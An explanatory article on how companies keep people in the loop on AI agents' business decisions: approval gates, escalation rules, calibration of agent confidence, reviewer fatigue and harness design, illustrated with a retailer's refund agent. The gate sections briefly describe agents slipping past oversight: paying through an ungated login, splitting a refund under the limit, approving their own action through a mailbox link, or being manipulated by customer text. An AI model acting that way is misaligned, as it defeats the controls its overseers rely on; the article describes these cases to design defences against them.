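# Real-Time Review of AI Agents' Decisions by Business Staff

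## What a review loop is and who takes part

Companies have begun to let AI agents make business decisions that clerks and managers used to make, such as refunding a customer, paying a supplier's invoice, changing a price or changing computer system settings. Many of these companies ask staff to approve, watch or correct the decisions as they happen. A review loop includes the agent's proposal, a person's verdict on it and any resulting change to the agent. People in the industry usually call this "human in the loop", a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, complains that companies use the phrase the way they say "sign this form" about a form that no one reads.

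### Agents and their decisions

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and then acts through software tools, in repeated steps. The model alone only produces text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, keeps track of what has happened and schedules checks. A model can propose a refund, but the harness sends the request to the payment system, so a company that wants a person to review refunds before they go through adds that step to the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a setting of the harness, which a company can adjust for each task, tool or policy without changing the model.

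An agent may take dozens of steps, such as looking up an order, on the way to one decision. A decision is a choice that changes something outside the agent, such as moving money, changing a price or refusing a customer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where a file was. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent: it gave the account it was using the colleague's name, and it sent its question to the wrong person. A reviewer who saw only those two actions could have stopped the damage without watching the other 96.

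### Three positions for a person

An *approval gate* makes the agent wait for a person's decision before acting. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the technology company Cognizant, told TechTarget that staff must sign off on any transaction that some of the company's internal agents initiate. A gate can prevent a wrong action altogether, but everyone has to wait for the decision.

In *live monitoring*, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. Decisions don't queue, but the person has to notice a problem in time to stop it. In *after-the-fact review*, a person checks decisions after they have taken effect. The reviewer has time to think and look things up, but can fix only what the company can still reverse.

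Zhou and colleagues list approval before execution and review after it as common patterns. They add "escalation triggers", under which the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops for a person to decide. These triggers determine which decisions reach the gate, where the person has the same role as at any other gate.

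The industry term "human-on-the-loop" leaves unclear whether a flagged transaction waits for human review. Hodjat uses it for processes in which agents decide more on their own and the system flags a transaction that is out of scope, sometimes because a second agent has spotted it. Such a process is an approval gate for a minority of cases if the flagged transaction waits for the person, and closer to monitoring if it goes ahead in the meantime.

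### One refund, from proposal to correction

At an imaginary retailer, a refund agent makes 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, roughly one every 14 seconds. It carries out 1,760 of them alone and sends the other 240, or 12%, to staff, who receive a new case every two minutes on average.

One of the 240 starts when a customer writes that a $400 coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank, and attaches a photograph. The agent looks up the order, the delivery record and the returns policy, and proposes to refund $400 to the customer's card. The proposal is a complete payment request that has not been sent. The harness then applies the retailer's selection rule, which sends the case to staff because the amount is above what the agent may pay alone. A $40 refund would have gone through without review. The harness holds the request back from the payment system, and the customer gets a message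 that an answer is on its way.

The reviewer (the person who has to judge this particular decision) is a returns specialist. She opens the case file, with the customer's message, the photograph, the order, the relevant policy clause and the agent's stated reason. The amount is right, but the agent has booked the refund as a change of mind, and the photograph shows damage in transport, which the retailer can charge to the carrier. She approves the payment and corrects the reason. She could also have rejected the proposal or asked for more information.

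Once she decides, the harness releases the payment, and the system records the proposal, the case file as she saw it, her change, her name and the times. Zhou and colleagues describe two uses for such records. People outside the agent need them to debug it, audit compliance and investigate incidents. The records are also used to revise the agent, for instance when repeated failures flag a stored procedure for revision. In the retailer's case, an engineer adds an instruction that a photographed crack counts as transport damage. Without this instruction, the specialist will have to correct the same mistake again. The agent has probably already made it in some of the smaller refunds that no person saw.

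### Who takes part and what each can decide

The people around such an agent are business stakeholders (people in the organisation with a stake in its decisions), the engineers who run it, and the customers it affects.

| Participant | Can decide | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Process owner, the manager responsible for the business process | What the agent may do alone, who reviews the rest, when to suspend the agent | Sets the amount above which a refund waits |
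| Domain expert | Whether a particular decision is right | Recognises transport damage |
| Risk or compliance officer | Which kinds of decision always need a person, including any for which the law demands one | Requires a person wherever there are signs of fraud |
| Internal auditor | Which decisions and verdicts to examine, and what to report to senior management | Draws a sample of last month's refunds |
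| Engineer | How to build the hold, and how to change the agent's instructions, tools and permissions | Adds the instruction about cracks |
| Affected customer | Whether to complain | Writes in when the refund fails to arrive |

The table leaves out "reviewer" because it is a role, usually filled by a domain expert and sometimes by a process owner or compliance officer. The auditor should not be a reviewer, since an auditor who approves refunds will later be auditing her own approvals.

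The people who can decide a case are usually not the people who can change the agent. The specialist knows that a cracked tank means transport damage but cannot edit the agent's instructions, while the engineer who can edit them should not decide what counts as damage. The specialist's corrections therefore have to be passed to the engineer, and they can easily get lost. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which issued a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, warns that the number of parties involved can diffuse accountability. It wants organisations to define the responsibilities of each party, including outside vendors.

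Formal responsibility is not enough if reviewers are penalized for exercising it. Leiva wants companies to name a person who answers for the decision and may say that it is wrong "without penalty", because otherwise nobody will intervene. A specialist whose manager measures her by cases closed per hour has the formal authority to object but little practical freedom to use it.

The customer rarely takes part in the review loop. She learns of the decision after the retailer has made it, and can then only complain. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, notes that organisations should give users enough information to hold the organisations accountable, which would at least help her make a better complaint. Complaints are also biased evidence of the agent's mistakes. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses $400 will probably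 complain, but one who receives $400 too much probably won't, so a retailer that judges its agent by complaints will miss most overpayments.

### Approving a decision and auditing the agent

Approval is a control on one case. The specialist's verdict settles what happens to the coffee machine refund, but even a correct verdict doesn't show whether the agent performs well overall. An audit gathers evidence on whether the agent and the controls around it work, and may leave every individual refund unchanged. Wang and colleagues separate the two in their map of an agent's run. One phase covers verifying a result and deciding whether to go on, and another covers reviewing traces and incidents, assigning ownership and updating policy.

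The refund example shows why one cannot replace the other. Suppose staff reject 12 of the 240 cases, or 5%. That rate is almost no help in estimating errors among the other 1,760, because the selection rule picked the 240 for being large or odd. To estimate those errors, someone has to check a random sample of the 1,760. If a random 100 contained three wrong refunds, the best estimate would be about 53 wrong refunds a day among the 1,760, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 150.

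An audit also has to cover the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, IMDA links it to systems that have been reliable in the past. Habituation is the decline in attention that comes from repeating the same approval many times. Either can make approval a formality, even though the record still shows that a person approved each action. IMDA therefore wants organisations to set checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight remains effective.

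One loop can serve both purposes with modest extra work. The retailer would add some randomly chosen refunds to the specialists' queue, ask for a reason with each verdict, and have someone else re-examine a share of the verdicts. Often this does not happen. On busy days, staff drop the audit sample because no customer is waiting for it. A screen with two buttons records a yes or a no but not the reason. The approval half is also easier to announce. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the ministry's summary of IMDA's framework, mentions only the approval checkpoints in its point about human accountability.

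### How common review loops are

There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025 and an online survey from late July to late October. The survey analysis uses the 86 of 306 valid responses that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. The paper reports that 68% of these deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. The survey questions do not support concluding from these figures that about seven in ten agents need a person's approval before acting.

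The 68% figure comes from 60 respondents who said how many steps the agent can run before it needs "user input". The user was whoever uses the system directly, which could be an employee, an outside customer or another piece of software. A shopping assistant that answers a question and waits for the customer's next message would therefore count as needing user input, although nobody at the company has reviewed anything. The number of steps can also differ from the number of decisions, since the agent with 98 actions had only two outside effects.

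The 74% figure comes from 31 respondents, so it represents about 23 systems. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of the output, and the manual methods included expert review, checking citations by hand, crowd ratings and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). A team whose experts tested the agent before launch but never looked at a live decision could tick the same box as a team that approves every payment. Because respondents could tick several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, the answers don't support the word "primarily".

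The sample is also skewed. Pan and colleagues recruited through agent-building events, an online course at Berkeley and their professional networks, and most of those who gave their role were engineers. Process owners and compliance officers might have described the same systems differently. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence, and the agents they studied date from 2025.

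The interviews are more informative about actual loops. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, which human engineers approve by carrying it out. The retailer's agent is riskier because it can make payments. Time seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect, since 66% of the 53 respondents who answered could tolerate a response time of minutes or longer, which leaves room for a short hold. Two of the interviewed teams, one working on insurance claims and the other on support for cloud engineers and business staff, had built loops that do both jobs. A language model scores its confidence in each of the agent's responses, and experts check the low-scoring responses and a random share of the high-scoring ones.

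## Choosing which decisions go to a person

The coffee machine refund went to a specialist because it was for $400, more than the agent may pay without approval. Companies have several other ways to pick cases and often combine them. The example company in a Microsoft training page uses the model's confidence, the financial impact, policy breaches and signs of ambiguity. Every method leaves some wrong decisions unreviewed, and it matters which ones.

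### Fixed lists, money limits, irreversibility and novelty

The simplest method is a fixed list of actions that always need approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and outside communications. AWS wants fixed rules like these to override any language model's risk rating, because a customer's message could contain text that manipulates the model into rating a dangerous request as harmless.

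A list sorts actions only by type. Every refund is a financial transaction, so a retailer that followed AWS's baseline literally would review all of them, whether for $5 or $5,000. A list can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. Changing a customer's bank details and paying a refund may each be harmless, but doing the first and then the second is a common pattern in fraud.

AWS allows one way of loosening the list. A reviewer can approve a narrow pattern once, and later actions that match it go ahead without review. The retailer might let the agent refund any parcel worth up to $60 that the carrier has confirmed as lost. The reviewer then uses her judgment only when she grants the permission. If the carrier later changes how it records losses, nobody is reviewing the refunds, which is presumably why AWS wants such permissions to be revocable and riskier ones to be reconfirmed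 at intervals.

A money limit requires no prediction about the agent, and it directs reviewers to the decisions where a single mistake would cost the most. But it misses small mistakes that the agent makes often. At $40 each, the estimated 53 wrong refunds a day among the retailer's unreviewed decisions would cost $2,120 a day. The limit also misses wrong refusals, because a refusal pays out nothing. Customers who work out the limit can also avoid review by splitting a large claim into smaller ones.

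Whether an action can be undone is a better guide to the potential damage than the amount alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people any that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. But a reversible mistake does little damage only if someone notices it soon. An engineer can undo a wrong price in seconds, but if the agent posts it at midnight and staff arrive at eight, customers have had eight hours to buy at that price.

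A novelty check compares each case with those the company used to build or test the system, and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, built one for a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The check flagged any day whose weather and river readings were further from the training data than those of 95% of the training days. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Sending every case to a person is safe, but the check is then no longer selecting which ones need review. This gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only on the assumption that reviewers made no mistakes and could handle any number of cases.

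The opposite failure, in which the right answer to a familiar case has changed, is harder to spot. If the retailer shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, a return on day 45 looks just like thousands of earlier ones, and the agent may approve it as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot catch such cases.

### The agent's stated confidence

A company can also ask the agent how likely it is to be right and review the decisions with low scores. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. After a coding agent produced a fix, another agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% with Claude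 Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, and hard programming tasks differ from refund decisions, so the retailer shouldn't expect gaps of this size and will need to compare its own agent's estimates with how often that agent is right.

To check whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, a business needs a few hundred decisions, each with the agent's confidence and an independent finding on whether it was right. The business groups the decisions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right. Suppose the agent stated 95% confidence for 200 refunds, of which 170 (85%) were right, and 70% for another 100, of which 64 were right. The gaps are 10 and 6 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of refunds in each group, is 8.7 points. This is the *expected calibration error*, which *Uncertainty Quantification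 for LLM Agents* (2026) describes as the usual measure.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it may seem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a formula for how many consecutive error-free cases a company needs before it can claim a low error rate with 95% confidence. It needs 299 cases to claim a rate below 1% and about 2,995 to claim a rate below 0.1%. The formula assumes the cases are independent, so 299 refunds from one faulty batch of coffee machines would not be enough to claim a rate below 1%.

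The retailer also needs to know whether wrong decisions get lower scores than right ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. An agent that gives 97% for every refund, and is right 97% of the time, has a calibration error of zero, but its scores can't help the retailer choose which cases to review. One test is to pick a right and a wrong decision at random, many times, and measure how often the right one has the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, reviews of finished fixes scored 58% with the GPT model, 55% with Claude and 51% with Gemini. Recalibration, which converts stated confidence into the accuracy seen in past cases, cut the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the same fixes would still be at the bottom of the list.

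Other results are somewhat more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds overconfidence but describes the confidence scores as useful for ranking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent's confidence against how its tasks turn out can make it a reliable early signal of failure. A retailer that rents its model from a vendor may not be able to retrain it this way.

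Some companies go further and let the agent decide for itself when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models recorded human decisions on hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case, had it make a prediction, and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. A retailer that swaps one model for another could find its queue doubled or nearly empty, even though nobody changed the selection rule. It is safer for the harness to apply the threshold than to leave it to the model.

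Even a perfect confidence score would not measure how much is at stake in a decision. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system in which several agents check each other and can ask for a clinician. The agents often asked for one even when their confidence was above 0.90, mostly in cases they had rated as high or critical risk.

### A second model's score, and random selection

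A second model can read each proposed decision and score its risk. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) works out the arithmetic for a cheap model that screens work for a stronger one, and the same arithmetic applies when a person does the second check. Suppose 40 of the retailer's 2,000 daily decisions are wrong, and the screening model flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Staff then receive 28 wrong decisions and 196 right ones, so seven out of eight cases in their queue are fine. The other 12 wrong decisions go through without anyone seeing them, however good the reviewers are.

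The second model may also miss the same problems as the agent. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any work had begun, all three gave the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Telling the checking agent to look for faults in a finished fix, instead of asking whether it was correct, reduced overconfidence. A model that screens refunds should probably be told, likewise, to look for a reason not to pay.

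Random selection uses none of these signals, so it is a poor way to find errors. At an error rate of 2%, a hundred random reviews turn up about two errors. But it can find kinds of mistakes that no one thought to write a rule for, and audit samples depend on it.

### Learning to defer

All of these methods are meant to find decisions that are likely to be wrong or costly. *Learning to defer* is a branch of machine learning for finding cases where a person is likely to judge better than the machine. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2018 paper by David Madras and colleagues.

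The training data contain the correct answer for each past case and usually also the answer that a person gave. In one version, the system uses these to estimate how likely the machine and the person each are to be right, and hands over the cases in which the person has the greatest advantage. More elaborate versions train the predictor and the deferral rule together. If a customer's photograph is too blurred to show a crack, both the agent and the specialist will be unsure. A system that has learned to defer might not send her the case, whereas one that uses only the agent's confidence would. The retailer would do better to ask the customer for another picture.

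According to Yu and colleagues, handing a set of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the model is. On their river data, the reviewer would have had to be right more than about 93% of the time, so one who was right 90% of the time would have made the results worse.

Their comparison is also a reason not to expect too much from learned rules. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. The penalty was 0.416 a day with a simple confidence threshold and 0.567 with a model trained to predict errors from six groups of signals, although the model ranked errors slightly better. Two adapted learning-to-defer methods had penalties of 1.048 and 1.310. Making every decision automatically, with a cutoff adjusted for the penalties, gave 0.596. The comparison covered only one river and one illustrative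 set of penalties, and the deferral methods learned from simulated experts. Still, a retailer would be sensible to start with a simple threshold and adopt a learned rule only if it does better on the retailer's own cases.

Applying this method to approval gates raises further problems. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes learning to defer as a choice in which either the model or the person decides. At an approval gate, however, the specialist sees the agent's proposal before she decides, and it may sway her, so her accuracy when working alone is the wrong measure to train on. The training data also become skewed once the system is running, because feedback arrives late and only for cases the system deferred (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026).

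Deferral may change how well people judge, because it changes the mix of cases they see. In tests by Pesenti and colleagues on chest X-rays, systems that handed over 10% of all images handed over between 38% and 48% of those showing a rare condition. The researchers then asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. Volunteers who saw equal numbers of each got 72% of the smooth ones right, while those whose set was 90% smooth got only 62% right. The researchers suspect that people grow uneasy after giving the same answer many times in a row and switch without good reason, though they call this explanation exploratory. The volunteers were not experts and saw no proposal from a machine, so the effect may differ in size for returns specialists.

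### When a review is worth its cost

If a decision has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong decision would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss without review is *p·L*.

A review costs *c* in staff time. The reviewer stops a wrong decision with probability *d*, the detection rate, so an expected loss of p·(1 − d)·L remains. She may also block a correct decision. Let *f* be the chance that she does this to any given correct decision, and *B* the cost, such as another round of messages with an annoyed customer. A decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so these blocks add (1 − p)·f·B on average. Review is the cheaper choice when

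c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·B < p·L

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves p·d·L on the right. A decision is therefore worth escalating when

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B**

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review, including the cost of mistakes made during it. Lonkar derives a similar rule for invoices and bank statements, but uses a single rate for the errors that remain after review.

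For the $400 refund, assume a 2% chance of error, a $2 review and a reviewer who never blocks a correct refund. If she catches 60% of wrong refunds, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × $400 = $4.80, which is more than it costs. She would need to catch 25% for the review to break even. Researchers have measured detection rates as low as 13.6%, at which a review saves only $1.09 and the retailer would lose less money by paying the refund without a review.

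Wrongly blocked refunds can also change whether a reviewer is worth asking. If the 60% reviewer also blocked one correct refund in twenty, at a cost of $60 each, the right side would rise from $2 to $4.94, and she would no longer be worth asking.

The rule in *Act or Escalate?* ignores how often reviewers catch errors, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the only cost of escalating a case is the reviewer's time. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $400, the agent would escalate any decision it has less than a 99.5% chance of getting right. The refund, at 98%, would always go to a person, even one who catches only 13.6% of errors.

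The formula also gives the refund amount above which review saves more than it costs. With a 2% error rate and a 60% detection rate, that amount is about $167. If the detection rate is only 13.6%, it rises to about $735. A retailer with inattentive reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases, at least until it has improved their detection rate.

Yu and colleagues show that when more decisions qualify for review than staff can handle, a company should choose those with the largest expected saving. At a detection rate of 60%, reviewing a $100 refund with a 15% chance of error has an expected saving of $9.00. The expected saving is $4.80 for the $400 refund and $3.60 for a $2,000 refund with a 0.3% chance of error. A money limit would rank them in the opposite order. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the extra waiting for other tasks in the cost of a review, so a decision needs a larger expected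 saving to qualify when reviewers are busy.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody knows *p* for a single refund, and the agent's own estimate may be far too optimistic. *L* is rarely just the amount paid. The formula also uses a fixed detection rate, however many cases the reviewer has already seen. It counts only the benefit to the case under review, but the specialist's correction of the coffee machine refund led to an instruction that prevents the same mistake in other refunds. That benefit could easily exceed $4.80, which is a good reason to review more cases than the formula alone would justify while an agent is new.

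### What if more review makes reviewers worse?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, examines what happens if reviewers tire. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a software package or deleting files. Turan deliberately chose mostly hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, 23 disguised or hostile ones, and 16 that look alarming, of which 12 are harmless. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

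Fixed rules gave a risk score to the clear cases and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Any action at or above a threshold went to a reviewer. Turan assigned very unequal costs to the possible mistakes:

| Turan's label | Cost if the agent acts alone | Cost if a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs and a reviewer who never errs, the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. The system could get every dangerous action (one with either of the lower two labels) reviewed only by sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones as well. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio and notes that a lower one would lead to fewer escalations.

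Reviewers may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. Turan limits the argument to judgments without an objective answer. Refunds can depend on facts, such as whether a tank cracked in transport, or on such judgments, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an exception.

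Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. Her reliability, meaning the chance that she stops a dangerous action, is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, load − capacity))

where the load is the number of reviews she has done so far. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each one. She is at 80% by the 35th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. The formula has no breaks in which she could recover.

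If the system escalates too little, dangerous actions run without review. If it escalates too much, they reach a reviewer who is too tired to stop them. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Let through when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
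| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation, so they are not evidence about how people behave. Language models simulated the reviewers who disagreed, a formula modeled reviewer fatigue, and one author decided which actions counted as dangerous. The best rate is below 100% because of the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and a study of real reviewers could find that they tire more slowly or recover after a break. The paper is useful for showing how much the results depend on that curve.

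The table also supports light review less than its main result suggests. Even the best policy sends 64% of actions to a person, because the scoring model is bad at telling these hard cases apart. Doubling the reviewer's capacity helps slightly more than choosing the best threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets 39% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and the best threshold.

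### Every consequential action, or fewer reviewed well

There is disagreement about whether a person should approve every consequential action. IMDA's checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions follow the view that one should, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* keeps people in charge of a similar list. The main argument for this view is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which of these actions will be wrong, given how poor the agents' confidence scores can be. The formula supports this view when losses are large. For a $50,000 supplier payment with a 2% chance of error, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors saves $136 on average, which pays for a fairly long review of the invoice.

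Others think that people who must approve too much stop reading what they approve. AWS says that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and wants reviewers only where their judgment changes the outcome. On this view, reviewing a routine case costs $2 and also uses up attention that the reviewer will need for the next dangerous one. But AWS gives no measurements for the claim, and Turan assumes that reviewers tire. The strength of the argument depends on evidence of whether real reviewers get worse as their load grows, and at what point.

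AWS and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would both automate trivial actions, but they differ on what to do when there are more consequential decisions than staff can judge properly. AWS would look for signs of fatigue and adjust the thresholds for review, which probably means letting the agent do more alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This second approach seems right where a single error could do damage that the company cannot absorb, or where the law requires human review. For refunds, where the worst case is a loss of a few hundred dollars, raising the limit for automatic approval is usually cheaper than making every customer wait.

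Either way, the company has to work with the number of cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an escalation percentage is not an operating policy until someone has worked out how many cases it will send to people. The retailer's 12% means 240 cases on an ordinary day. If a holiday sale doubles the number of decisions the agent makes, the same specialists will get 480 cases. The process owner should decide before the sale whether to raise the limit or let refunds wait.

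## Pausing, stopping and reversing an agent's action

While a refund is waiting for a person's approval, the retailer's software must hold the payment, and after approval it must issue exactly the refund that was approved. Decisions that the agent carries out alone are not held this way, so staff need ways to stop the agent and correct what it has already done.

### How an approval gate works

For the coffee machine refund, the pause at the gate has six steps.

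1. The harness intercepts the tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool, the order, the amount and the card, and stores it.
2. The harness saves the agent's state, which includes the conversation so far, the results of its lookups and the step it has reached. The specialist may answer in two minutes or the next morning. Without the saved state the agent would have to start again, and a language model may propose something different the second time.
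3. The harness sends the case to someone with the authority to decide it. A specialist might be allowed to approve up to $1,000, for example, and a manager anything above that.
4. The specialist gives her verdict, and the system records it together with the exact request to which it applies.
5. Just before execution, the harness checks that the facts behind the approval still hold, that the approval hasn't expired and that the agent still has permission to pay refunds.
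6. The harness sends the payment request once and gives the result to the agent, which tells the customer.

If the specialist rejects the refund, the agent receives the rejection as the result of its tool call and continues. It may try something else, such as store credit or two refunds of $200 that each fall below the limit. The harness should therefore apply the limit to the total of everything the agent proposes for the same order.

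A gate works only if the agent can't bypass it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, put enforcement outside the agent so that the limits don't depend on the agent restraining itself. For the retailer, this means that the payment system accepts refund requests only from the gate. If the agent also has a login for the payment provider's website, it can pay refunds there without going through the gate. 11/11 AI's *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure*, a vendor's white paper, describes an outside layer that makes unchecked actions impossible "within the governed perimeter". A forgotten login is outside that perimeter, so the layer wouldn't block refunds made through it.

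### How a correct approval can lead to a wrong payment

Suppose the specialist approves the refund at 10:00, but the payment system is down until 10:20. At 10:10 a colleague refunds the same customer by phone. The approval was correct at 10:00, but if the harness acts on it at 10:20, the customer gets a second refund. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *DIR minified*, an engineering design note, recommends tying each decision to a snapshot of the facts behind it and checking those facts again immediately before execution.

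The company has to choose which changes to an order cancel an approval. If any change does, a refund goes back to the queue when the customer corrects her phone number. For a refund, the relevant facts are probably the amount paid, any earlier refund, the status of the order and the current returns policy. Even if the harness checks these facts again just before paying, a colleague could still issue the refund in the fraction of a second between the check and the payment. Only the payment system can prevent this, by checking and paying in a single operation. It could, for instance, accept the refund only if the total refunded on the order is still zero.

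The request can also change after approval. This happens easily if the harness just tells the agent to go ahead and the agent writes the payment request again. The new request might contain a different amount or card, because the model made a mistake or because text in the customer's message manipulated it. *DAS Execution Finality* (2026), a draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website and not one of its standards, describes the general problem. Often one system approves an operation and another carries it out, and often nobody compares the evidence for the approval with the operation about to run.

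The harness can solve this by sending the stored request. It can also calculate a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if any character changes, and compare the fingerprints before and after approval. When the specialist changes the reason for the refund to transport damage, she changes the request, so the harness needs to calculate the fingerprint after her correction. A fingerprint won't reveal a difference between the request and the agent's summary on her screen, so the screen should take the amount and the card directly from the request.

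Another problem is that retrying a request can repeat a payment. If the harness sends the $400 payment and the connection fails before a reply arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through. Without a retry, the customer may get nothing, but with one, she may get $800. The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique code that the harness attaches to the request. The payment system stores the code, and if it receives the same one again, it returns the first result instead of paying twice.

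The harness must create the key once for each approved decision and reuse it for every attempt. *DIR minified* derives the key from the context of the decision. That context must include more than the customer and the amount. Otherwise, refunds for two broken $400 machines would count as one refund, and the customer would lose $400. If the payment system doesn't support such keys, the harness must check whether the first payment went through before it tries again.

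A gate also fails if the person who wants the payment can approve it. An employee might ask the agent to refund her own purchase, then approve the case when it reaches her queue. A rule against approving one's own requests won't prevent this if the system lists the agent as the requester. The harness has to record the person the agent is acting for and exclude her from the approvers and their backups. The agent must not be able to approve anything either. If approval is given through an emailed link and the agent can read the specialist's mailbox, it can open the link and approve the action itself.

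### When nobody answers

Every gate needs a rule for a request that reaches its deadline without a verdict. The harness can refuse the request, pass it to another person or go ahead with it.

| At the deadline | In the refund example | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The harness cancels the payment and the agent tells the customer | Customers with valid claims go unpaid | Large or irreversible actions, and any for which the law requires a person |
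| Pass it on | A second specialist gets the case, then her manager | The backup knows less about returns, or is also away | Most cases during working hours |
| Go ahead | The agent pays the $400 | No person has reviewed the payment | Small actions that the company can reverse |

Ascend's *SLA and Escalation*, a vendor's documentation for approval software, describes the middle option, passing the case to someone else. A company using the software sets a deadline for each workflow, from one hour to more than 24. The software warns the approver before the deadline, then sends the request to a backup if the approver hasn't answered. The company can add more backups, but the last one may not answer either, so the process owner still has to decide whether the action is refused or goes ahead when nobody answers.

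Expected cost is a reasonable guide to that choice. If the refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, paying it without review costs 0.02 × $400 = $8 on average. If refusing a valid claim costs $60, the figure used earlier, refusal costs 0.98 × $60 = $58.80 on average, so the agent should go ahead. For a $50,000 supplier payment with the same chance of error and a $500 penalty for paying late, going ahead costs $1,000 on average and refusing costs $490, so the harness should refuse.

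But the refunds that reach the deadline are probably wrong more often than average, since reviewers tend to put off difficult cases. With these costs, refusing becomes cheaper than approving once about 13% of the refunds that time out are wrong. Customers could raise the error rate if they learn that claims made on a Friday evening go through without review. The retailer can also refuse for now and promise an answer on the next working day. If that costs $10 in goodwill, waiting is cheaper than approving once about 2.4% are wrong. That is so close to the ordinary error rate that the retailer should usually wait.

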